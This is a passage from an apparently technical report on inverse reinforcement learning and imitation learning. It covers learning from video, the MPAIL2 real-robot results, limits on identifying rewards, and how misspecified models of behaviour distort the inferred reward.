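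Their most realistic test used data from people searching for an item in a computer menu. The observer knew how long each search took and whether the item was there, and had to infer how long the eyes rest on each spot, how long it takes to select an item, and how likely the user is to remember the menu's layout. The simulated user loses one unit of reward for every millisecond and gains 10,000 for finding the item, or for giving up when it isn't there. The method compares the average and spread of simulated search times with the real ones, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which values of the three unknowns to try next.

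In the best fit, simulated users rested their eyes for 260 milliseconds at a time and had an 80% chance of remembering the layout. When the item was present, simulated searches took 980 milliseconds on average and real ones took 970. But the simulated users made 3.1 eye movements per search, compared with 2.2 for real users. The method had not used eye movements in the fit, so the mismatch suggests that the simulated users matched the total time partly by searching differently from real users.

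This approach produces reusable reward parameters and measures their uncertainty. It assumes optimal behaviour, but it can also infer limits such as poor memory, so a slow search may be explained by those limits rather than by a lack of hurry.

### From images to rewards

With video, the learner observes images instead of states. One solution is to train a network to estimate states from images. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer* (2022), the learner trains this network by filming itself while recording the state of its own body. It then applies the network to the demonstrator's video and its own, and a discriminator compares the estimated states.

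Other methods measure how closely the learner's images resemble the demonstration. One, described by Burnwal and colleagues, trains a network on videos of a task filmed from several angles. The network learns to give images of the same moment similar features, whatever the angle, and images of nearby moments different features. The reward is how close the learner's features are to the demonstrator's. Another method avoids the need for synchronised cameras by training a network to predict how far apart in time two images are.

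These rewards stay fixed while the learner trains, so a new learner could use them, but they measure resemblance to a recording and may not reflect the demonstrator's reasons. Torabi and colleagues note that when the reward compares images step by step, all the demonstrations have to proceed at the same pace. A learner can also earn reward for resemblance without doing the task. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a pen in a box. If the reward depends mainly on the last stage, the robot can earn some of it by moving to the box without the pen.

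The survey lists learning from ordinary third-person video, such as that on YouTube, as an open problem. Many existing methods need someone to trim out the irrelevant parts, or work only when the camera angle changes little. The survey also criticises most studies for measuring success by the learner's return on the task, because a learner can earn the same return while behaving quite differently from the demonstrator.

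### Learning on a real robot in 40 minutes

MPAIL2, the system behind Han and colleagues' real-robot result, learns a reward, a model of the environment and a policy at the same time. It uses no simulator or pretraining. For the pick-and-place task, it received ten demonstrations from a person operating the robot, with the actions removed. They contained 1,025 transitions, recorded as small images from two cameras and readings from the arm.

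The system repeats these steps:

1. An encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers $z$, and a dynamics model predicts the next $z$ for any action. Both learn only from the robot's own experience.
2. A reward network scores transitions. It learns to give high scores to the demonstrations and low scores to everything the robot has done so far:

$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[r(z, z')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[r(z, z')\big] - \text{a penalty that keeps } r \text{ smooth}.$$

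3. A value network estimates the reward to come, and a policy network suggests sequences of actions.
4. A planner tries out many sequences in the learned model, including some of the policy's suggestions, favours the ones with the highest predicted reward, and acts on the result. The robot adds what happened to its record.

Han and colleagues compared MPAIL2 with behaviour cloning, which was given the demonstrator's actions, and with reinforcement learning, which was given those actions and a reward supplied by people. They trained each system three times per task. All had the same number of demonstrations, and the reinforcement learner had as much practice as MPAIL2.

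| Task | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, final version | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 94% | 0% |
| Pick-and-place | 82% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% | 0% |
| Pushing a block, table camera only | 63% | 59% | 26% | 0% |

The 82% for pick-and-place, which the robot reached in under 40 minutes, comes from the best version saved during training. Han and colleagues identified that version by testing the saved versions afterwards, which a user without success labels couldn't do. The final version reached 68%, still far above behaviour cloning. The choice of version matters more in block pushing, where the final one did worse than behaviour cloning. The zeros for reinforcement learning show only that it learned too slowly from images. It reached about 60% in a simulated pushing task where it received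 the exact state instead of images.

Removing the planner cut success at pick-and-place to 16%, and removing the dynamics model as well cut it to zero. The learned reward changes quickly early in training. The policy network lags behind these changes, but the planner can use the latest reward immediately. Letting the reward shape the encoder as well made training unstable, and in four of five test runs the encoder stopped distinguishing usefully between observations.

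The test with only the table camera is the closest to learning from video. MPAIL2 did more than twice as well as behaviour cloning in that test, but the video showed the same robot filmed by the same camera. The system has not yet learned from a video of a person or of a different robot.

MPAIL2 trains its reward against all of the robot's past behaviour, so the reward is less likely than GAIfO's to flatten out as the robot improves. Han and colleagues also reused a trained system to learn placing in the opposite direction. Its best version reached 94%, compared with 53% for a system trained from scratch, but the final versions were close, at 47% and 43%. The gain shows that the robot's experience carried over. It doesn't show that the first reward had captured what the demonstrator wanted, because the robot learned a new reward for the new direction.

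### Why matching copies mistakes

MPAIL2's problem statement assumes that an optimal expert produced the demonstrations. Its objective, like GAIfO's, defines good behaviour only as matching those demonstrations. Suppose Alice is inattentive and breaks the vase by walking into it on one crossing in five. A learner that matches her perfectly will break it just as often. If the learner never breaks the vase, breakages occur only in Alice's demonstrations, so the discriminator rewards them more than anything else.

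Fitting a reward with a noisy behavioural model can avoid this when mistakes are rare. In the earlier example, a detour reduces Alice's reward by 1. If she breaks the vase in 20% of crossings, the best fit is $w \approx -2.4$. A robot that plans optimally with this weight takes the detour every time, because the model treats her mistakes as noise. But if she is looking at her phone and walks into the vase in 80% of crossings, the best fit is $w \approx +0.4$, which implies that she slightly enjoys breaking vases. A robot that plans optimally with this weight breaks the vase every time, which is worse than if it copied her.

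MPAIL2 learned to recover from some mistakes. At first, its robot continued the demonstrated movement after missing an object, but after about ten minutes it began to retry the grasp. The robot learned to correct its own mistakes because the reward encouraged it to return to states in the demonstrations. If the demonstrator had often dropped the object, the same reward would have encouraged the robot to drop it too. To do better than the demonstrator, the learner needs more information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best.

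## What can observed states never settle by themselves?

An observer can learn more about Alice's reward from more footage of her, but even unlimited footage would leave some questions open. Researchers call a reward identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, except for differences that don't matter for its intended use. A robot with its own task needs to know the reward more precisely than one that only copies Alice's walk.

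Suppose an observer knows the dynamics and how often Alice takes each action in every state, and correctly assumes that she follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with a known $\alpha$ of 1. This observer knows far more than any in the earlier sections.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose Alice can reach the door by turning left and crossing a carpet, or by walking straight on and breaking a vase. Her first step earns her nothing on either route. The step to the door earns 3 from the carpet and 1 from the broken vase. As before, with these totals she turns left with probability 88%. Now suppose instead that stepping onto the carpet earns her 2 and the step from there to the door earns 1. The totals are still 3 and 1, so she still turns left 88% of the time. However many of her walks an observer watches, they can't tell whether stepping onto the carpet earns her anything.

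The two rewards differ by potential shaping. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, here 2 to the carpet and 0 to everything else. Shaping pays Alice the potential of each state she enters and charges her the potential of each state she leaves:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the example. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The differences between the actions' values stay the same, so the policy does too.

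Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that can lie behind a given maximum-causal-entropy policy. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ the best policy and $v$ its value:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

We can't infer $v$ from Alice's behaviour, so one number per state remains free. In a room with 10,000 states and five actions, a reward consists of 50,000 numbers, of which the policy fixes 40,000. Setting $v$ to zero gives the reward $\alpha \ln \pi$, which is in effect what Qin and colleagues' method learned. This reward fits any policy perfectly, but it assumes that Alice never looks ahead.

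An optimal Alice would reveal even less. In the earlier example, where a detour lowers her reward by 1, she would go round the vase every time whether a broken vase was worth −1.1 or −100 to her. If a noisy Alice goes round 88% of the time, the observer can infer a value of −3, because in the model how often she slips depends on how much reward she loses by slipping.

Another ambiguity arises when rewards depend on where an action happens to lead. Alice's choice depends only on the average reward of each action, so the observer can shift reward from one possible next state to another without changing her behaviour, as long as each action's average stays the same. This is called redistribution over next states. Suppose a careless route breaks the vase half the time. Alice may lose 2 when the vase breaks and nothing when it survives, or she may dislike the route itself and lose 1 either way,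 for an average of −1 in both cases.

Both ambiguities matter once the dynamics change. With a sturdier vase that breaks 10% of the time, the average loss on the careless route is 0.2 if Alice minds breakages and 1 if she dislikes the route itself. In the carpet example, suppose the robot works in a second room where turning left leads into a cupboard and ends the trip. Under the original reward, turning left earns 0 and going straight earns 1. An observer who stored the shaped reward as "turning left earns 2" would send the robot into the cupboard.

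Potential shaping is harmless in a new environment if the robot recalculates the shaping reward from the states it enters and leaves. The cupboard has a potential of 0, so the shaping reward for turning left would be 0. The error arises because a reward stored by state and action includes the old room's dynamics. Rawat and Rust add that some predictions about new environments are the same for every reward that fits, so an observer who needs only those predictions can ignore the ambiguity.

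### Rewards that score only states

RLSP's reward depends only on the state, so it cannot assign a reward of 2 to turning left. This restriction often removes the ambiguity. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that shaping can turn one state-only reward into another only if the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action. If only constant potentials have this property, Alice's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant added to every state's reward.

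Cao and colleagues give a simple test for environments where every action has only one possible result. Two states are linked if Alice can reach both in one step from the same state. Her policy determines the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

A chequered floor can fail this test. If Alice has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, she alternates between black and white squares whatever she does. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 (slightly more if she discounts later rewards) from that of every white square therefore doesn't change her choices. If she can also stand still, each square becomes linked to its neighbours and the ambiguity disappears. Adding a vase doesn't bring the ambiguity back, because from the square in front of it Alice can take one step that breaks the vase or another that leaves it whole.

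Identification is harder when actions have random outcomes. Suppose Alice has only two routes. One always chips the vase, and the other leaves it whole half the time and breaks it half the time. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route equally often. She does the same if a whole vase is worth 1 to her, a chipped one 0 and a broken one −1, because both routes then average 0. Cao and colleagues show that the test with links still works if each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states. This example doesn't meet that condition, because it has two actions and three outcomes.

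These conditions also limit what an algorithm can recover. Adversarial IRL, a relative of GAIL, trains one network for the reward and another for the potential to try to separate the two. Kang proves that it finds the true reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are linked and training ends in a perfect match. The guarantee requires all four conditions.

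Hand-written features narrow the possibilities further, because the observer only has to find a few weights. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that even the added constant can be identified if no combination of the features gives every state the same reward. But this precision depends on the features being right.

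### A second environment or a known reward

The observer can settle the question about the carpet if Alice also walks through the room with the cupboard. She turns left there with probability 27% under the original reward and 73% under the shaped reward, which is stored as 2 for turning left.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are generally enough to determine a reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on actions, provided the dynamics differ sufficiently. Rolland and colleagues show how to check this condition. The observer builds a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments and computes its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The unknowns in these equations are Alice's value functions in the two environments, each with one number per state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the rank is one less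 than the number of unknowns.

Two people in the same room can serve the same purpose if they share a reward but differ in patience. The condition for identifying the reward is then the same as for a state-only reward from one person. In practice, the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in them can change the rank. The observer also has to know that the reward was the same in both cases. RLSP can't make these comparisons because it gets only one state from one room.

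Economists often can't move people into a second environment, so they assume they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In a study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher specifies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which the anchor is to stop reading, with a reward of zero. Researchers use choice frequencies to infer how much better or worse each other action is than the anchor, then use the anchor's known reward to work out the rewards of the other actions.

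Suppose Alice either stays where she is or goes to the door, either choice ends the episode, and she goes 88% of the time. Going is then worth 2 more than staying, so it is worth 2 if staying is worth 0, and 3 if she enjoys staying and it is worth 1. Kang calls the anchor (here, the value assumed for staying) "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that the anchor doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit, but this means a wrong anchor can fit just as well as the right one, and may then lead to wrong predictions for a new environment.

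### What hidden actions conceal

When the actions are hidden, the observer may no longer be able to work out Alice's policy. The loss is greatest where different actions have the same effect. Suppose that Alice can leave a heavy box where it is, lift it across the room or push it there, and that leaving it is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that the box moves is

$$P(\text{moved}) = \frac{e^{u_{\text{lift}}} + e^{u_{\text{push}}}}{1 + e^{u_{\text{lift}}} + e^{u_{\text{push}}}}.$$

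If the box moves on two days out of three, the two exponentials add up to 2. Lifting and pushing might both be worth 0, or pushing might be worth 0.64 and lifting −2.3, in which case she almost never lifts. An observer who sees only where the box ends up can't tell which is true, even after a thousand days, but one with a record of her actions could.

A state-only reward avoids this problem by assuming that actions carry no reward or penalty of their own. An observer who knows the full policy can test that assumption. In the room with 10,000 states, comparing one action with the four others in every state gives 40,000 equations for 10,000 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits if and only if these equations have a solution. An observer who sees only one final state can't run this test. Even unlimited samples of the final state would show only how often each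 state occurs, which amounts to 9,999 independent numbers.

The interpretation of the vase also depends on effort. Let $c$ be the reward Alice loses by taking the detour and $w$ the reward she gets from a broken vase. She leaves the vase whole with probability $1/(1 + e^{w+c})$, which depends only on the sum $w + c$. If the vase survives 88% of her crossings, the sum is −2. The earlier answer of $w = -3$ relied on knowing that $c = 1$. If she has a sore knee and $c = 3$, then $w = -5$. If she enjoys the view along the way and $c = -2$, then $w = 0$ and she doesn't care about the vase. A photograph of the whole vase can't separate these explanations, but watching her cross the room after someone had removed the vase would.

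Even an observer who sees all of Alice's actions can't learn how much she values things she can't influence. Suppose the heating in her building follows a timetable she can't change, and she loses 2 units of reward for every cold hour. She loses the same amount whatever she does in that hour, so the loss doesn't affect her choices. If she puts on a jumper, the observer learns how much she values the jumper in the cold, but not how much she values a warm room. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the environment contains a variable the demonstrators can't influence, no number of demonstrators can make the full reward identifiable, even if the variable behaves differently in each demonstrator's environment.

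The missing preference does no harm while the robot can't control the heating either, but it matters once the robot gets a thermostat. Similarly, RLSP cannot infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere.

### Opposite rewards behind the same behaviour

So far the observer has known how Alice turns her wishes into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They use the word "planner" for what this report calls a behavioural model, and ask which pairs of model and reward could have produced a given policy. Three such pairs explain why Alice goes round the vase 88% of the time:

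| Value of going round | Value of going through | How Alice chooses | Chance of going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Favours the higher value | 88% |
| −3 | −1 | Favours the lower value | 88% |
| Any | Any | Ignores her reward and goes round 88% of the time | 88% |

In the first row she wants the vase whole. In the second she would prefer it broken but consistently acts against her own wishes. In the third her behaviour reveals nothing about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a general preference for simple explanations will not pick out the right pair. The argument has four premises:

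1. The observer knows Alice's policy in every state and nothing else about her.
2. For any reward and any policy, some behavioural model turns that reward into that policy.
3. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is much more complicated than that.

Premise 1 generously assumes that the observer knows what Alice would do in every situation, so watching her in a second environment no longer helps to separate the rows of the table. Questioning her doesn't help either, because her answer is one more action, and an Alice who always acts against her wishes would presumably give the wrong answer.

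Premise 2 follows immediately from choosing a model that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. Ruling out that model because it ignores the reward, and so is not a model of choice, already assumes something about Alice. It would also leave the model in which she always acts against her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider deriving the model from evolution, by treating human biases as efficient shortcuts in the environments where people evolved. They say this seems extremely difficult in practice and would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's.

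Premise 3 measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any pair that fits can generate Alice's policy with one short extra instruction that applies the model to the reward. So the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest program for the simplest pair. A few more lines of code turn the policy into an absurd pair. One such pair gives Alice a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and has her always take the action with the highest immediate reward. Another reverses both the reward and the choice rule. The pair in which Alice is indifferent needs only the policy and a reward of zero.

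Armstrong and Mindermann tested several ways round this result:

- Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent Alice, because running her model takes no longer than running the policy.
- Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the model also fails, since each absurd pair keeps one of the two extremely simple.
- Requiring the reward and the model to be about equally complex excludes all three absurd pairs. But an observer could then combine them, using one in half the states and another in the rest, and the requirement has no justification except that it avoids the problem.

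The premise is weak where it says "almost as simple", because a common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program. Ten extra bits is very little code, but it makes an explanation about 1,000 times less probable. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, this prior could strongly favour it over the absurd ones. The reversed pair is harder to exclude, because "maximise" and "minimise" take about the same space in most programming languages. Either could be a few bits shorter, depending on the language.

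The case against simplicity as a guide therefore rests heavily on premise 4, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between and within cultures, so any account contains information about the person who gives it as well as about Alice. Despite a long search, nobody has found a simple method that turns behaviour into preferences.

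This evidence shows that people disagree about which account is reasonable. It gives weaker support to the claim that every reasonable account is long. If Alice's brain contains something like a set of wants and a procedure for acting on them, the shortest program for her behaviour might have the same structure, and the reasonable pair would then be only slightly longer than that program. Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward and have given good reasons to doubt that adding a preference for simplicity would determine it, but they have not proved that simplicity would favour the wrong pair.

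Looking inside the agent might provide the missing information, but only if the observer can tell what the agent's internal variables represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the programs that produce it would differ. To read either program, the observer has to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

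People constantly infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond favouring simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

The observer can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Suppose a robot must either protect or break a vase, and one of these is worth 1 and the other −1. If it doesn't know which, any fixed choice risks the maximum loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for every policy the robot could follow, some reward function makes its expected loss at least half the maximum possible.

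### Beliefs and preferences in economics

The poker player's two possible motives go with different beliefs about her opponent's hand. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, in which people make a series of decisions with lasting consequences, have long faced this ambiguity. They try to infer a person's reward, patience, and beliefs about what each action will lead to, but Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone don't determine all three. With ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten independent numbers. The beliefs alone consist of 180, because each of the 20 state-action pairs needs nine independent probabilities.

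Suppose Alice chooses between a careful route and a careless one, and takes the careful one 88% of the time. The careless route must then seem 2 units of reward worse to her. If she believes it always breaks the vase, the penalty for a broken vase is 2. If she believes it breaks the vase half the time, the penalty is 4, and if she believes it does so one time in ten, the penalty is 20. Her choices determine only the product of the penalty and the probability she assigns to breaking the vase.

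The usual remedy is to assume rational expectations, meaning people's beliefs match the true probabilities. RLSP assumes this too, because it uses the true dynamics to plan on Alice's behalf. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that never estimate the dynamics still make this assumption implicitly.

When the reward is known, economists can sometimes infer beliefs from behavior. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers could reasonably assume that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They then used the direction of each serve to infer what the players believed about their chances. The researchers attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. An observer who had assumed correct beliefs would have had to explain the same serves by some preference other than winning.

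Kang proves that maximum-causal-entropy IRL and the standard economic model have the same equations if the hidden influences on people's choices follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with matching scale. No record of states and actions can then show which model is right, but the two models have different implications for how a robot should act. In the economic model, if Alice walks through the vase one morning, she had a reason that the observer couldn't see, and the robot should let her. If her randomness is error, as in the Boltzmann model, she would have been grateful for a warning.

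### What near-optimality buys

To weigh one reward against another, an observer needs the probability of Alice's behaviour under each. Armstrong and Mindermann write this as a sum over behavioural models:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

The observer can't compute the sum without $P(p)$, the probability of each model. Even unlimited data about $\pi$ can't replace $P(p)$, because the data affect only the other factor, so the observer has to make some assumption about behaviour.

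The observer's conclusion about what Alice wants depends on their prior assumptions about how she chooses. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that she wants the vase whole (values 3 and 1) and that she wants it broken (values −3 and −1). The observer also gives a 90% probability to a model in which she favours higher values and 10% to one in which she favours lower values. After one detour, the odds that she wants the vase whole are about 4 to 1. After five detours they are 9 to 1, and they stay there even after five million. The observer becomes certain that she consistently goes round the vase, but can't tell whether she does so because of her wishes or in spite of them. If the two models are equally probable, the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many detours she makes.

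If the observer assumes that Alice is near-optimal, the second model has probability zero, which excludes the indifferent Alice, and every detour multiplies the odds by 7.4. The observer still cannot resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping or learn how Alice feels about the heating, because those ambiguities remain even when the behavioural model is correct.

Under the weaker assumption that Alice favours better options to some degree ($\beta > 0$), the observer can still infer from her detours that she prefers going round. The observer can't infer how strongly she prefers it, because her behaviour determines only the product of $\beta$ and the gap in value between the two options. To weigh Alice's concern for the vase against a longer walk for the robot, the observer needs the size of the gap, and gets it by assuming how often she makes mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred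 reward can be wrong even though it fits everything she did.

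## How wrong can the reward be if the behaviour was not near-optimal?

Suppose Alice doesn't care about vases and goes round this one only because she has never noticed the direct path. An observer who finds the vase whole after five crossings has learned nothing about her wishes, because it would have survived whether breaking it was worth 0 or −3 to her. The odds between the two values should still be even. But an observer who assumes that Alice knows the room and is Boltzmann-rational will repeat the earlier calculation, get odds of 377 to 1 in favour of −3, and end up 99.7% confident that she minds breaking the vase.

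More data makes this error worse. After ten crossings the odds are about 142,000 to 1. With the Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1, the observer's estimate of the weight on a broken vase falls from −1.7 after five crossings to −3.6 after fifty and −5.5 after five hundred, although the true value is 0. The error grows because the observer counts each crossing as a new decision to spare the vase, when Alice never made any such decision.

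The data also give the observer no sign of the error, because a large negative weight predicts an unbroken run of detours almost perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that even with full records of actions, the observer would get a well-defined reward that need not be the agent's own.

Alice's ignorance of the path is a large departure from near-optimal behaviour. Theorists have mostly studied small departures, because an observer might hope that an almost correct model of behaviour gives an almost correct reward.

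### What it means for a model to be robust

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two behavioural models. The real one, $g$, turns Alice's true reward $R^*$ into the policy she follows. The observer's model, $f$, may be different. The observer has unlimited data, so knows her policy exactly, and settles on some reward $R_h$ that would produce this policy under $f$:

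$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

In the example above, $f$ is the Boltzmann model, while $g$ turns every reward into "always go round".

In that paper, the inferred reward counts as correct if it has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order. Neither standard can distinguish a small error from a large one. In their 2024 work, Skalse and Abate therefore measure the distance between two rewards and allow an error of up to $\epsilon$. They call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

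1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\epsilon$.
2. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\epsilon$.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
4. The two models differ for at least one reward.

Condition 1 limits the error when the model is wrong, and condition 2 limits it when the model is right. Condition 3 ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under the model. Condition 1 fails if even one pair of rewards violates it.

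The optimality model fails condition 2 for any small $\epsilon$ in all but the most trivial environments. For example, reward weights of −1.1 and −100 on a broken vase lead to the same optimal policy but can rank other policies differently.

### The STARC distance

The definition needs a measure of how far apart two rewards are. The difference between their weights is unreliable because it can be large even when the rewards rank all policies the same way, as happens when one reward's weights are double the other's. If both rewards are close to zero, the difference is small, but they can still rank all policies in opposite orders.

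Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance, which compares only what two rewards imply about policies. They first replace each reward with the one that has the smallest norm among all rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states. They then rescale each replacement to norm 1. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results.

Suppose Alice can go round the vase (worth −1), walk through it (worth $w$) or wait outside (worth −2), and the true value of $w$ is −3. The table gives the distance for several wrong values of $w$.

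| Inferred w | Ranking, best first | STARC distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | round, wait, through | 0.14 |
| −1.5 | round, through, wait | 0.50 |
| 0 | through, round, wait | 0.87 |

The reward with $w = -5$ ranks the three options correctly but is slightly wrong about policies that choose between them at random. Tossing a coin to decide between going round and walking through is exactly as good as waiting under the true reward, but worse than waiting under $w = -5$.

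A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that is indifferent between all policies is 0.5 away from every reward that isn't, so an observer with an error of 0.5 might as well have learned nothing. (Skalse and Abate also put unrelated rewards at about 0.5, but their formula gives 0.71 for two rewards at right angles.)

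The distance also limits how much true reward a robot can lose by relying on the inferred reward. If the distance is small, a robot that changes to a policy the inferred reward rates at least as highly as its current one can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward, but if the distance is large, some such change loses a large share. These guarantees apply to only one environment, because the distance is calculated using that environment's dynamics and discount factor.

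### Mistakes that do no harm

A wrong rationality parameter is harmless if the observer knows the full policy. If Alice has $\beta = 0.5$ and the observer assumes 1, every inferred gap in value is half its true size, so the ranking of policies is right and the STARC distance is 0. Skalse and Abate prove this for the Boltzmann model and for the corresponding weight $\alpha$ in the maximum-causal-entropy model. They also prove that any other mistake in either model can make the inferred reward rank some policies wrongly.

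The result holds only if the observer can rescale the whole reward. In the vase calculation, the observer fixes the detour's penalty at 1 and can adjust only $w$. If the true $w$ is −3, an Alice with $\beta = 0.5$ takes the detour 73% of the time, and the observer infers −2. A robot choosing between breaking the vase and taking another route with a known penalty of 2.5 will then break the vase, which Alice would not have wanted.

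The Boltzmann model tolerates much larger departures from its assumptions if the inferred reward only has to give the same best policies as the true reward. Skalse and Abate show that the demonstrator's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as the best action in each state is the most common and every other action occurs sometimes. Suppose a broken vase is worth −3 to Alice, but she daydreams and walks round it only 60% of the time. The observer infers a value of about −1.4, and a robot with that reward still goes round the vase in this room. The guarantee no longer holds when the worse action is more common, as in the example where Alice looked at her phone and walked into the vase in 80% of crossings.

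This result does not cover maximum-causal-entropy agents, because they sometimes favour a worse option that leaves more choices open later. RLSP assumes the demonstrator is this kind of agent.

### Small changes to the policy

Even if Alice's policy is close to what the model predicts, the inferred reward can be far from the true one. Skalse and Abate show that a behavioural model rules this out exactly when it turns rewards that are far apart into policies that are far apart. They prove that no continuous model does so. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward makes only a small change in the policy, and both the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models are continuous. With these models, the error in the inferred reward can be arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1, however small the difference between Alice's policy and the predicted one.

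The proof relies on agents who are nearly indifferent. Alice goes round 50.25% of the time if she prefers it by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if she prefers walking through by 0.01. A slight habit of keeping to the right could shift her choices by that half a percentage point, and the observer would infer the opposite of her real preference.

Excluding rewards whose values are all close to zero doesn't help, because a reward can be large even when almost none of it depends on what Alice does. For example, she might earn 100 at every step wherever she is, plus 0.01 for sparing the vase.

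This makes the theorem less alarming than it first appears. In the example where the observer reverses Alice's preference, she loses only 0.01 when a robot breaks her vase. The STARC distance is still at its maximum because it measures the loss as a share of what is at stake. If the observer knows that Alice prefers one option by at least 1, it also knows that she chooses that option at least 73% of the time, so a disturbance would have to shift her choices by more than 23 percentage points to reverse the inference.

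When a lot is at stake, small disturbances can also distort the size of the inferred weight. Alice walks through the vase in 1.8% of crossings if a broken vase is worth −5 to her, and in 0.01% if it is worth −10. If the true weight is −10 but she is distracted in one or two crossings out of a hundred, the observer infers about half that weight.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that assuming the wrong discount factor or dynamics can lead to a reward with the wrong best policies. They presumed that nearly correct assumptions would lead to nearly correct policies, but left the question open. Their 2024 theorems show that this is not guaranteed, because the standard models are not $\epsilon$-robust to a mistake in either assumption, however small, for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5.

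An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a badly wrong reward because of potential shaping. Suppose Alice can reach the door across a carpet or through the vase. Her discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.95. Any reward that fits her behaviour in the observer's model will fit equally well if we subtract 95 for stepping onto the carpet and add 100 for stepping off it, because $-95 + 0.95 \times 100 = 0$. With Alice's discount factor, these changes add up to $-95 + 0.9 \times 100 = -5$. The two rewards therefore give the carpet route values that differ by 5 for her, so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

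A smaller mismatch between the discount factors can produce the same disagreement if the numbers are larger. For example, with discount factors of 0.949 and 0.95, subtracting 4,750 and adding 5,000 would be enough. The limit is 0.5 because if two rewards fit equally well but are almost a distance of 1 apart, any answer is about 0.5 or more away from one of them. In practice, the observer can't expect to know the discount factor exactly, since measurements of how people discount the future vary widely.

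When the observer's model of the dynamics is wrong, redistributing reward over next states can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the observer believes that a careless route breaks the vase half the time, while Alice knows that it does so 40% of the time. The route might earn −2 when the vase breaks and 0 when it survives, or −12 when it breaks and +10 when it survives. Both rewards average −1 in the observer's model, so both fit. At the true probability of 40%, the first averages −0.8 and the second +1.2. If the careful route earns 0, it is the better route under the first reward, but the careless route is better under the second. Skalse and Abate give an example in which two rewards agree completely on a slippery floor and are exact opposites on a dry one.

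With the correct discount factor and dynamics, all of these rewards would rank policies in this room the same way. The observer's choice among them therefore matters only if the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong, but even a small error is enough.

### An adversarial demonstrator

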